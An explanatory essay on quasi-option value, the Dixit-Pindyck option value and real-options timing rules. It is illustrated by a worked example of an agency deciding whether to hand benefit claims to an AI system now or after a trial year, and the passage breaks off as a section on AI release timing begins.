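# Quasi-Option Value and the Price of Keeping AI-Driven Decisions Reversible

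## Why an irreversible choice can fail even when its expected benefit is positive

Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker gains from being able to act on new information later because it has not yet taken an irreversible step. The idea comes from the environmental economics of the 1970s, where the irreversible step was clearing a forest or building on wild land. It applies to any irreversible choice that can be delayed and would be made better with more knowledge. Handing decisions over to an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be such a choice.

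Suppose a public agency rules on benefit claims in its 100 offices and can hand the claims over to an AI system now or in a year. If it does so now, it gains $10 million in the first year. Later gains or losses depend on how good the system is, which nobody yet knows. With probability 0.8, the system works well and the agency gains a further $100 million. With probability 0.2, it makes costly mistakes and the agency loses $200 million. Once the agency has handed the claims over, it cannot take them back.

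The usual way to judge such a gamble starts with its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. The good outcome contributes 0.8 × 100 = 80, the bad one contributes 0.2 × −200 = −40, and the first year adds a certain 10, for a total of 50. An economist would also discount the later amounts, because money that arrives next year is worth less than the same money today. At a rate of 5 percent, 100 next year is worth about 95 now. The claims example leaves out discounting to keep the sums simple. The net present value (NPV) is the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now rather than never, with later amounts discounted to today. Acting now is worth 50 and never acting is worth 0, so by the usual test the agency should go ahead.

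That test compares adopting the system now with never adopting it, but the agency can also wait. Suppose it waits a year, and trials elsewhere show by then whether the system is good or bad. The agency then adopts a good system and rejects a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Adopting now does have an expected benefit of 50, but waiting is worth 30 more because the agency avoids an expected loss of 40 and gives up only the first year's benefit of 10.

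### What has to be true for waiting to win

Uncertainty, irreversibility, and information still to come must all be present. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents the three conditions together. The claims example shows what happens when any one of them is missing.

Without uncertainty, the agency has nothing to learn by waiting a year. If it already knows the system is good, it gets 110 by starting now and 100 by starting late. If it knows the system is bad, it never starts. If the agency could take the claims back at no cost, it would start now, collect the 10, and withdraw at the end of the year if the system proved bad. That plan is worth 10 + 80 = 90, more than the 80 from waiting. And if the agency learns nothing during the year, waiting only delays the same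 gamble, which is then worth 40 because the first year's gain is lost. The quasi-option value is the difference between that 40 and the 80 that waiting is worth when the agency learns whether the system is good.

The information must also be able to change the choice. If the bad outcome were only a small gain of 20, the agency would adopt the system whatever it learned, so learning would have no value. In the OECD chapter's example, a forest can be preserved or converted to farmland, and the information does change the choice. After a wait, preservation is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, while conversion is worth 140 either way.

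Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to define. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. He separates an ethical conception, on which certain environmental harms differ in kind from other losses, from an economic one, which concerns the value of staying flexible when the future is uncertain. The claims example uses the economic conception. Graham-Tomasi (1993) gives a strict version of it in *Quasi-Option Value*, under which a position is irreversible if nothing the decision-maker can do will change how matters develop from there. Few real positions meet that definition. A cleared primary forest, for example, may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology. For practical purposes, then, a choice is irreversible if nobody can undo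 it later, or if undoing it would cost too much to be worthwhile. Spending on equipment that has only one use can also be irreversible in this sense.

People may hand AI decisions that they do not fully understand, and they may be readier to do so because they expect to be able to take them back. The agency could keep every legal right to switch the system off and still have nobody to do the work once its experienced claims officers have left. If it had believed the handover was reversible, it would have valued acting now at 90 and chosen that over waiting, which was worth 80, when the expected value of acting now was actually 50.

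### Arrow and Fisher's forest, Henry's highway

Arrow and Fisher (1974) first worked this out with land in mind, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They began from their colleague Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They concluded that, in certain important cases, uncertainty reduces the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some extent. According to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, their immediate inspiration was a 1967 article in which John Krutilla called for public protection of places of natural beauty, as lasting public goods that markets give nobody a reason to provide. Arrow and Fisher identified a further value of preservation, which exists only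 because destruction is irreversible and knowledge is still growing.

Dasgupta restates their model with a forest and two dates. At the first date, the owner decides how much to clear, for example for mining, and each unit cleared brings a known immediate benefit. Cleared land is a net loss in one of two possible states of the world and a net gain in the other, and on average it is a gain. At the second date, the owner learns which state is true and can clear more.

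If clearing were reversible, the owner could clear now whenever the immediate benefit was positive, then decide again after learning whether clearing does harm. But land cleared irreversibly at the first date is still cleared at the second, even in the state where it does harm. Clearing now is therefore better than waiting only if the immediate benefit exceeds the loss in the bad state, multiplied by the probability of that state and discounted to the present. For the agency, the immediate benefit is 10 and the weighted loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40. The shortfall of 30 equals the advantage of waiting calculated above.

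The size of the good outcome appears nowhere in that comparison. Raise the agency's possible gain from 100 to 1,000 and the NPV of acting now climbs to 770, yet waiting is then worth 800 and still wins by 30. The agency collects the large gain either way, a year's start apart. So a person who is convinced that an AI system will probably do enormous good has given a reason to adopt it eventually, and has said little about whether to adopt it today. (The point depends on the wait being short and costing only the first year's 10; a delay that ate into the large gain itself would be another matter.)

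The result depends on several assumptions. Full information arrives at the second date, whether or not any land has been cleared. Each unit of land brings the same benefit as the last, so the best plan at the first date is to clear everything or nothing. The result can fail if clearing only part of the land could be best. The owner does not have to be risk-averse, meaning willing to pay something to avoid a gamble. The owner in the model is risk-neutral and values a gamble at exactly its expected value, as the agency does, so the caution comes entirely from the expected-value calculation.

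In parallel work the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether planners should destroy public forests to build a ring highway around Paris. He criticized planners' habit, which persists today, of replacing each uncertain quantity with its average and deciding as if that average were certain. He showed that this leads them to take the irreversible decision more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral.

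In the claims example, a planner who averages first replaces the 100 and the −200 with a single figure of 40. Acting now then appears to be worth 10 + 40 = 50 and waiting appears to be worth 40, because if the average were certain, a year's delay would only lose the 10. Averaging doesn't change the value of acting now, but it leaves out the value of being able to turn down a bad system. In a choice of this form, it can only understate the value of waiting, so any mistake it causes is to commit too early. Henry called the result the irreversibility effect. In general, the prospect of learning makes it better to commit less now to what cannot be undone.

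Graham-Tomasi argues that the mere prospect of better research into the value of tropical rainforest should lead to more conservation today, even though the research may find that the forest is worth less than people now believe. Similarly, the agency doesn't need to suspect that the AI system is worse than advertised to have a reason to wait. It thinks the system is probably good, but a bad finding would be useful only before the handover.

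Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested in the laboratory whether people actually choose this way. They examined how subjects' choices change when they can expect more information, and found strong support for Henry's result. This is encouraging evidence about individuals facing a clearly posed problem, but weaker evidence about ministries and firms, which face deadlines and rivals and are seldom given the probabilities.

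There is little evidence on how large the effect is outside the laboratory. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A 2008 survey by Corrigan and colleagues suggests a larger effect. They asked people about improvements to water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, and estimated that the compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would otherwise pay. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and percentages based on answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. Together, the two studies give little reason to assume that the value of waiting is always large or always negligible.

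### An older "option value"

Economists were already using the phrase "option value" for something else. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park, whose owner charges each visitor the most they would pay and still cannot cover the costs. On ordinary reasoning the park should close. Weisbrod objected that some people who are not visiting now, and may never visit, would pay to keep the option of visiting. The owner cannot charge them, so closing the park may be a loss to society, and a public subsidy may be justified.

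*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traces the long dispute that followed the proposal. Much of it concerned whether option value was anything new. Millard Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", consumer's surplus being the amount by which a good is worth more to its buyer than its price. Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod by likening the payment to an insurance premium. Later writers made the dispute tractable by settling on a definition of option value as the amount someone would pay now for guaranteed access, minus her expected surplus. Suppose someone has a one in ten chance of visiting a park, and the visit would be worth 50 dollars to her above its cost. Her expected surplus is 5 dollars. If she would pay 7 dollars today for a guarantee that the park will be there, the option value is the extra 2 dollars.

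The extra comes from her attitude to risk, and Graham-Tomasi attributes all of this older option value to risk aversion. It can even be negative, depending on her preferences. She also learns nothing about the park in the meantime. The agency in the claims example, by contrast, is indifferent to risk and gains from waiting only because of what it will find out.

Long also dismissed one of Weisbrod's conditions, that restarting a closed service must be very expensive. He thought it showed only that correct decisions matter more when wrong ones are costly to reverse. Seven years later, that was close to Arrow and Fisher's whole subject. The overlap has confused the terminology ever since. Henry used the old phrase in the title of his other 1974 paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, and by 1980 Reiling and Anderson were complaining that the irreversibility effect was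 called both "quasi-option value" and "true option value". They wanted to keep plain "option value" for Weisbrod's idea. Finance has since used the same term for the value of being able to postpone an investment, so anyone who meets a figure for "option value" has to check which of these quantities it measures.

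## Calculating the value of waiting in a two-period decision

In the claims example, comparing 50 with 80 is enough to settle the choice. But the 80 combines the 40 that the agency would get by adopting the system late without learning anything and the 40 of quasi-option value that learning adds. A better trial raises only the quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a procedure for separating the two amounts when there are two periods and a yes-or-no choice in each.

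Let x₁ be 1 if the agency acts in the first period and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be the same choice in the second period. Because acting is irreversible, x₂ must be 1 if x₁ is 1. Let θ be what the agency does not yet know, which here is only whether the system is good or bad. The first period's benefit is u₁(x₁), and the second period's, discounted to today, is u₂(x₁, x₂, θ). For the agency, u₁(1) is 10 and u₁(0) is 0. If it has adopted the system by the second period, u₂ is 100 if the system is good and −200 if it is bad. If it has not, u₂ is 0.

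### Four values and the differences between them

The calculation works backward from the second period, because the value of waiting depends on what the agency will do then. In the formulas, E means the expected value over the possible states, and max means the better of the two second-period choices.

1. Not acting now, with learning: Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The agency makes the best choice in each state, and the average comes afterwards. For the agency this is 80, as before.
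2. Not acting now, without learning: Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The superscript stands for postponement. Now the average comes first and the choice second. The average is 40, which beats 0, so the agency adopts late and the value is 40.
3. Never acting: Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], which is 0.
4. Acting now: V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] = 10 + 40 = 50. One figure is enough here, because the agency has no choice left to make in the second period and any news arrives too late to use.

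Three subtractions give the quantities that matter:

- QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 80 − 40 = 40
- SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 40 − 0 = 40
- NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 50 − 0 = 50

Simple option value (SOV) is Traeger's name for the value of being able to act later, given that one does not act now and learns nothing in between. QOV and SOV are equal in the claims example only by coincidence. If a good system brought 150 instead of 100, SOV would rise to 80 and QOV would stay at 40.

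Neither SOV nor QOV can be negative. For SOV, this is because an agency that waits can still decline. For QOV, it is because someone who knows the true state can still make the choice she would have made without knowing it, so the knowledge never leaves her worse off on average. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the best payoffs in each state is at least as large as the best average payoff from a single choice.

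### The decision rule and its proof

According to Traeger's Proposition 1, acting now is strictly better than waiting if and only if NPV > QOV + SOV. Waiting is better if the sum is larger than NPV, and the timing makes no difference if they are equal. The agency's NPV is 50 and its QOV and SOV are 40 each, so it waits and is better off by 30.

Acting now beats waiting when V(1) > Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0), the value of never acting, from both sides makes the left side V(1) − Vⁿ(0), which is the NPV. The right side becomes Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0). Adding and subtracting Vᵖ(0) splits it into [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)], which is QOV + SOV. Acting now therefore beats waiting when NPV > QOV + SOV.

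The proof doesn't depend on the particular probabilities or payoffs, and Traeger notes that the two periods' benefits need not be separate amounts that are added together. But it assumes that the choice is all or nothing and that there is only one date to reconsider it.

### The most first-year benefit worth giving up

Arrow and Fisher's test compares the immediate benefit with the weighted loss, which is 40 for the agency. The QOV is also 40, so it equals the largest first-year benefit worth giving up to wait.

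This happens because SOV is the value of taking the same gamble a year later, which loses only the first year's benefit. If that benefit is b, SOV equals NPV minus b, and the rule NPV > QOV + SOV reduces to b > QOV. An official who can estimate b and QOV can then decide without calculating NPV or SOV.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used the same shortcut on a partly hypothetical case. A perennial wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain area of the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeding it with ordinary corn might spare farmers from reseeding every year. Fisher and Hanemann supposed a one in four chance that preserving the area would bring any such benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion. The expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from developing the land and about $0.76 billion from preserving it, which strongly favors development. The option value, by which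 they mean the QOV, was still $0.328 billion, and they concluded that nobody should develop the land now unless the current benefits of doing so exceeded those of preservation by more than that. Because the probabilities are assumed, the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of what the land is worth.

The shortcut works only if the agency would still adopt the system after a year of learning nothing. In the following table, the first-year benefit stays at 10 while the chance that the system is good varies.

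| Chance that the system is good | NPV | SOV | QOV | Waiting minus acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 107 | 97 | 2 | −8 |
| 95% | 95 | 85 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 60% | −10 | 0 | 60 | 70 |

Acting now makes sense only if the agency is more than 95 percent sure that the system is good, even though the NPV is positive at anything above about 63 percent. QOV is small when the agency is nearly certain, because the news will probably confirm what it already believes. QOV peaks at about 67, when the chance of a good system is two in three and an agency with no further information would be indifferent between adopting and rejecting the system.

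The shortcut fails in the bottom row. At 60 percent the system loses 20 on average after the first year, so an agency that learned nothing would never adopt it, and SOV is 0. The agency should give up as much as 80 in first-year benefit to avoid committing, which is more than the QOV of 60, because waiting also avoids the average loss of 20. With a first-year benefit of 10, the ordinary NPV test already rejects the handover at these odds, and the agency needs the QOV only to see that it should reconsider in a year.

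### When the wait may fail to reveal the harm

So far a year's wait has always revealed whether the system is good. Real trials miss things. Suppose that if the system is bad, the wait reveals it with probability p, and that a good system never looks bad. (This p is a probability and has nothing to do with the superscript in Vᵖ.)

After waiting, the agency adopts the system unless the trial shows it is harmful. A good system still contributes 80 to the expected value. The probability that the system is harmful and the trial misses it is 0.2 × (1 − p), and the loss is then 200, so waiting is worth 80 − 40(1 − p), or 40 + 40p. Waiting without learning is still worth 40, so QOV = 40p. Acting now is worth 50 because it includes the first year's benefit of 10, so waiting is better only if 40p > 10, which means the trial must catch more than one in four harmful systems (p > 0.25).

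If p = 0.5, the trial has a 10 percent chance of finding harm, in which case the agency rejects the system. Otherwise, the agency's confidence that the system is good rises from 80 to about 89 percent, and the system is then worth about 67 on average. The expected value of waiting is therefore about 0.9 × 67, or 60. This is 10 more than the value of acting now, a third of the advantage waiting has when the trial always detects harm.

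False alarms also reduce the value of a trial. If the trial wrongly flags a good system as bad with probability f, the agency loses 100 in 0.8f of cases, and QOV falls to 40p − 80f. A trial that catches 75% of bad systems has a QOV of 30 if it never raises a false alarm, and 22 if it flags 10% of good systems. If it flags 25% of good systems, QOV is 10 and the agency might as well act now. At 37.5%, acting on an alarm is no better than ignoring it, and QOV is 0.

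The general result behind these calculations, which Graham-Tomasi gives, goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. If one trial's results are those of another with random noise added, the noisier trial is never worth more, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. A trial that catches half of all harmful systems is like one that catches all of them, except that half the bad reports are then lost at random.

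The size of p depends partly on whether the harm appears in tests or only once the system is in use. It also depends on how much effort somebody makes during the wait.

### Two easy mistakes

The agency should weigh QOV against NPV minus SOV, because by waiting it gives up only the difference between adopting now and adopting later. That difference is 10 and QOV is 40, so the agency should wait. The first-year shortcut can lead a hurried reader to leave out SOV and compare QOV with the full NPV of 50. The agency would then act now and lose 30 compared with waiting. In Traeger's version, NPV > QOV is a necessary but not sufficient condition for acting now.

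In one of his examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal chances, so its NPV is 1. Waiting one period reveals the return but multiplies all the amounts by a discount factor β, the value today of 1 received next period. SOV is then β and QOV is half of β. If β is 0.95, QOV is less than half the NPV, so anyone comparing only those two would invest immediately. But QOV + SOV is 1.425, which is more than the NPV, so waiting is better. Investing now is better only when β is below two thirds, a far steeper discount than most investors apply. In his simpler example, the return is 2 or 0, NPV and SOV are both 0, and QOV alone gives the right answer, so someone who learned the subject from cases like this could easily miss the SOV.

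The opposite mistake is to count a delay as learning. If the agency learns nothing during the year, QOV is 0, the rule compares 50 with 40, and the agency should have acted at the start. Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate (2005) called SOV minus NPV, the gain from delay without learning, the "pure postponement value". In the claims example it is −10, so waiting is better only if QOV is more than 10.

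Officials who postpone a decision because they expect to know more next year should be able to say who will find it out and which finding would make them refuse the system. Suppose the agency runs no trial of its own and relies on news from elsewhere, which gives it a one in ten chance of hearing about a harmful system's mistakes. QOV is then 4, but waiting costs the agency 10.

### Freeman's objections

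In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman published an article that appeared to dispute both of Arrow and Fisher's conclusions, that QOV is positive and that the prospect of information strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman had calculated the net benefit of waiting and called it QOV. The net benefit is the advantage of waiting over acting now and can be negative, while QOV is what learning adds to the value of waiting.

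The agency's example shows why QOV should not be confused with the net benefit of waiting. With a first-year benefit of 10, QOV is 40 and the net benefit of waiting is 30. If the first-year benefit rises to 60, QOV is still 40, but the net benefit of waiting falls to −20, so the agency should act at once. Learning would be just as useful to an agency that waited, but waiting now means giving up too much first-year benefit. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never denied that acting at once can be the right choice. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, but the lower benefit may still exceed the cost.

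They also described QOV as a tax. An official who ignores the coming information compares acting now, worth 50, with waiting without it, worth 40, and so she acts. If she is charged the QOV of 40 for taking the irreversible step, acting is worth 10 to her and waiting is still worth 40, so she sees the correct advantage of waiting, which is 30. A smaller charge, such as 15, would also have changed her decision here, but only a charge equal to the QOV leads her to the right decision whatever the first-year benefit is.

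Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that QOV comes out of a properly structured decision analysis and is not an input to it, as long as the analyst allows for future information from the start. Such an analysis already includes the value of learning. If the agency calculates that waiting is worth 80 and then adds 40 for quasi-option value, it counts the learning twice and will keep waiting even when the first year's benefit is 60 or 70. The OECD chapter quotes a later textbook by Freeman and colleagues, in which they conclude that someone who already knows how to make the best sequence of decisions does not need to calculate QOV. Fisher and Hanemann still thought QOV was useful for correcting the results of analysts who average the possible outcomes first, the habit Henry had criticized.

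Freeman's other, more substantial argument was that if the only way to learn the consequences of development is to develop, waiting yields no information and the case for some early development grows stronger. Miller and Lad had independently made the same argument. Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but disputed how often it applies. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a structure off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil. But someone who wants to know whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses can study the plants, and clearing the forest will not help. Fisher and Hanemann thought most of the decisions to which economists had by then applied QOV were of the second kind, where the uncertainty was mainly about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, but they called the matter an empirical question.

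They added that even when people can learn only by developing, much depends on how much development it takes. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. That assumption gives little support for handing over all 100 offices, because the agency could learn everything by handing over one and keeping the other 99 as they were.

### Why the same decision can give 80, 40 or 30

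Writers use "quasi-option value" for more than one quantity. Each is the value of waiting with learning, which is 80 for the agency, minus a different term.

| Subtracted from 80 | Result | Act now only if |
|---|---|---|
| Never acting (0) | 80 | NPV is greater than the result |
| Waiting without learning (40) | 40 | NPV is greater than the result plus SOV |
| The better of acting now and never acting (50) | 30 | the result is below zero |

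The OECD chapter favors the third figure, though it mentions that some analyses use the first. Traeger uses the second and calls the first the full value of sophistication. Two economists who report the agency's quasi-option value as 30 and 40 may therefore agree about what the agency should do. In this example, the third figure also equals the option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined for business investment. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and quasi-option value were the same, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing that they differ.

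The agency's value of information, as decision theorists define it, is also 30. To show why this differs from the QOV, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) suggest imagining a survey that asks the head of the agency what she would pay to learn whether the system is good. If she had already decided to wait a year, she would pay up to 40, which is the QOV, because her position is worth 40 without the information and 80 with it. If she had not yet decided whether to wait, she would pay up to 30, which is the value of information in the whole decision, because without the information she would act now and get 50.

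Fisher and Hanemann state that option value is at least as large as the unconditional value of information. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) had already reached the same conclusion, against what it described as recent claims in the literature. The abstract of *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the overall problem. This means a lower bound, since an upper bound would contradict the 40 and the 30.

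Quasi-option value (QOV) and the value of information can differ because information is worth most to someone who can use it. If the agency would wait with or without the prospect of learning, the two values are equal. For example, both would be 40 if the handover cost 5 in its first year instead of bringing in 10. If the agency would act now in either case, as it would with a first-year benefit of 60, the value of information is 0 because nobody will use it, but QOV is still 40. The claims example lies between these cases, since the agency would wait if it expected to learn and act now if it did not. Hanemann warns that some of his conclusions change when the decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. According to Graham-Tomasi, the tax that corrects a careless official can then differ from the value of information.

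The agency should pay at most 30 for the trial, even though the QOV is 40. Suppose a firm offers to find out during the year, with certainty, whether the claims system is good, and charges 35. Accepting would leave the agency with 80 − 35 = 45, which is less than the 50 it would get by handing over the claims at once.

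## Deciding when to act if the wait can last any length of time

If a year of trials finds no harm, the agency can run another. Suppose each year of trials has an even chance of exposing a harmful system, and each further year of delay makes adopting worth another 10 less. Acting at once is still worth 50, and waiting one year is worth 60, as before. Waiting two years and then adopting unless a trial has found harm is worth 61.5, and waiting three years is worth 58.5. The agency should therefore wait two years. If neither year of trials finds harm, its confidence that the system is good will have risen from 80 to about 94 percent. The expected loss from delaying a third year would then exceed the expected benefit of more trials.

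The best plan is to wait until the evidence passes a threshold and then act. Economists who study business investment have a general method for finding such thresholds when the decision has no deadline.

### When a project is worth enough to start

The method treats the chance to invest as a "real option" because it resembles a financial call option, the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 working paper published in a journal in 1986, McDonald and Siegel considered a firm that can pay for a project at any time but cannot get the money back, while the project's value changes randomly. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the approach to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

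Let W be what the project is worth today and C what it costs. The model assumes that W follows a geometric Brownian motion, so it changes by a random percentage in each short interval, with a constant average and spread. The yearly spread is the volatility, σ. The model also uses the interest rate, r, and the payout rate, δ, which is the yearly income from a finished project, such as rent from an apartment building, as a share of the project's value. The firm gives up this income by waiting, so δ is the cost of delay. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that if δ were zero, the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became.

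Suppose the firm plans to invest when the value first reaches some level W\*. It will then gain W\* − C, but on a date that nobody can know in advance. In this model, a dollar received on that date is worth (W/W\*)ᵏ today, where

k = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

The plan is therefore worth (W/W\*)ᵏ × (W\* − C). A higher W\* brings a larger gain but a longer wait. The plan is worth most when

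W\* = C × k/(k − 1)

Because k is greater than 1 whenever δ is positive, the multiple k/(k − 1) is also greater than 1. A firm that invests as soon as a project is worth slightly more than it costs invests too early.

Pindyck sets the interest rate r and the payout rate δ at 4 percent, and in one case the volatility σ is 20 percent. Then r − δ is 0, σ² is 0.04 and 2r/σ² is 2, so k = 0.5 + √2.25 = 2. The multiple is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel had also found that a multiple of 2 could be right for "surprisingly reasonable" inputs.

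For example, if a project costs $100 million and is worth $150 million, investing today has a net present value of $50 million. Investing when the project's value reaches $200 million would bring a gain of $100 million. Waiting for that is worth (150/200)² × $100 million, or about $56 million, so the firm should wait. Once the value reaches $200 million, the firm should invest because there is nothing more to gain by waiting.

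The multiple rises quickly with volatility.

| Volatility | k | Value at which to invest, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |

The more income a decision-maker gives up by waiting, the lower the multiple of its cost that a project's value must reach to justify acting. At 20 percent volatility, doubling the payout rate from 4 to 8 percent cuts that multiple from 2 to about 1.4.

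Volatility also makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, but makes firms slower to use it. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land that might hold oil while spending less on developing it. Oil prices had fallen, but future prices had become less certain.

A firm that gets the threshold somewhat wrong loses little. If the project is worth 100 today, the best plan, which is to invest when its value reaches 200, is worth 25. Plans to invest at 150 or 300 are each worth about 22.

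### Why only the bad news matters

Higher volatility makes both large rises and large falls more likely, but only the falls are a reason to wait. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Bernanke argued that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information gained. In the published article of 1983, he added what he called the "bad news principle", that only possible bad news about a project affects whether to invest now or wait.

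Pindyck's introductory example of real options, a widget factory, shows why waiting can be worth more than investing now. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

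If the good price were $250 instead of $150, building now would be worth $800 and waiting $886. The advantage of waiting would still be $86. As in Arrow and Fisher's forest, the size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice here, because a firm that waits still builds the factory when the price is good. But if the good price were $150 and the bad price were $70 instead of $50, building now would be worth $400 and waiting would still be worth $386, so the firm should build at once.

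In *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, Maoz extends the point to profits that change continually. He shows that the profit process can change without moving the threshold for investing, provided the changes affect only sufficiently high profits.

### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Dixit and Pindyck defined the value of being able to postpone a project as the difference between two amounts. The first is the most the decision-maker can expect if it may act now or later and will learn in between. The second is the most it can expect if it must act now or never. In the notation used earlier for the claims example, the Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is

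DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)} = max{50, 80} − max{50, 0} = 30

Being able to wait adds 386 − 300 = 86 to the value of the widget factory investment. For the $100 million project, it adds about $6 million when the project is worth $150 million, and nothing once the project is worth $200 million.

Traeger's Proposition 2 gives a decision rule based on the DPOV. If the DPOV is positive, the decision-maker should wait. If it is zero, the ordinary NPV test works, so the decision-maker should act now if NPV is positive and otherwise never act. In the earlier case where the first-year benefit is 60 and the agency should act at once, both maxima are 100, so the DPOV is 0 although the QOV is still 40.

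Traeger's Proposition 3 states how the DPOV relates to QOV and SOV, the value of being able to act later without learning anything. His formula has four terms, but it simplifies to

DPOV = max{NPV, QOV + SOV} − max{NPV, 0}

For the agency this is again 80 − 50 = 30. The DPOV can also be larger than the QOV. If the handover cost 5 in its first year instead of bringing in 10, NPV would be 35 and the DPOV would be 80 − 35 = 45, because the agency would save 5 by waiting even if it learned nothing. The two are equal if NPV is zero or less and nobody would adopt without learning more. For example, if the agency thinks the system has only a 60 percent chance of being good, both are 60.

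### Whether the two option values are the same

Fisher claimed in his 1997 working paper, which a journal published in 2000, that the two values were always the same. He wanted environmental economists to have a "license" to use the much larger literature on business investment. His proof made two changes to Dixit and Pindyck's definition. First, he replaced the option of never investing with the option of waiting without learning and then choosing, on the ground that an owner who leaves a forest alone this year can still clear it next year. The DPOV then became

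max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}

Second, Fisher said that the terms common to both parts would "vanish" in the subtraction, leaving Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the QOV. But V(1) cancels only if waiting is the better choice in both parts. For the agency, the first part is 80 and the second is max{50, 40} = 50, so the difference is 30, whereas Fisher's cancellation gives 40.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws in the proof. They split the DPOV into the QOV and the gain from delay without learning. For the agency, these are 40 and −10, so its DPOV is 30. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, used Hanemann's earlier work to establish when the two values coincide. Traeger's formula covers every case in the two-period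 problem, including those in which the agency should act now or never.

An official who uses the QOV in place of the DPOV, or the reverse, can make the wrong decision. Suppose the first-year benefit is 35. Acting now is worth 75 and waiting is worth 80, so the agency should wait. An official who ignores the coming information values waiting at only 40. A charge equal to the QOV, of the kind Fisher and Hanemann described, reduces the value of acting to 35, so she waits. A charge equal to the DPOV of 5 reduces it only to 70, so she acts.

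*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Fisher conceded in 2005 that QOV and the DPOV are equal only in special cases. It recommends giving up QOV for practical work because QOV stays the same when the benefits of acting now change, and because the decision-maker also needs SOV to use it. QOV also needs a fixed date for the later decision, which an open-ended wait doesn't have. These are good reasons to prefer the DPOV for deciding when to act, but QOV shows how much of the case for delay depends on learning, which an agency choosing between trials needs to know. The paper also says Hanemann was wrong to treat the value of information as a lower bound on QOV, but that conclusion depends on equating the value of information with the DPOV. When the handover costs 5 in its first year, the DPOV is 45, but learning whether the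 system is good is worth at most 40, so the bound holds.

### Patches and pivots in AI releases

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) applies the real-options method to the timing of AI releases. He tries to explain why AI companies go long periods without a release, then put out a burst of small updates, and only occasionally replace the underlying model.

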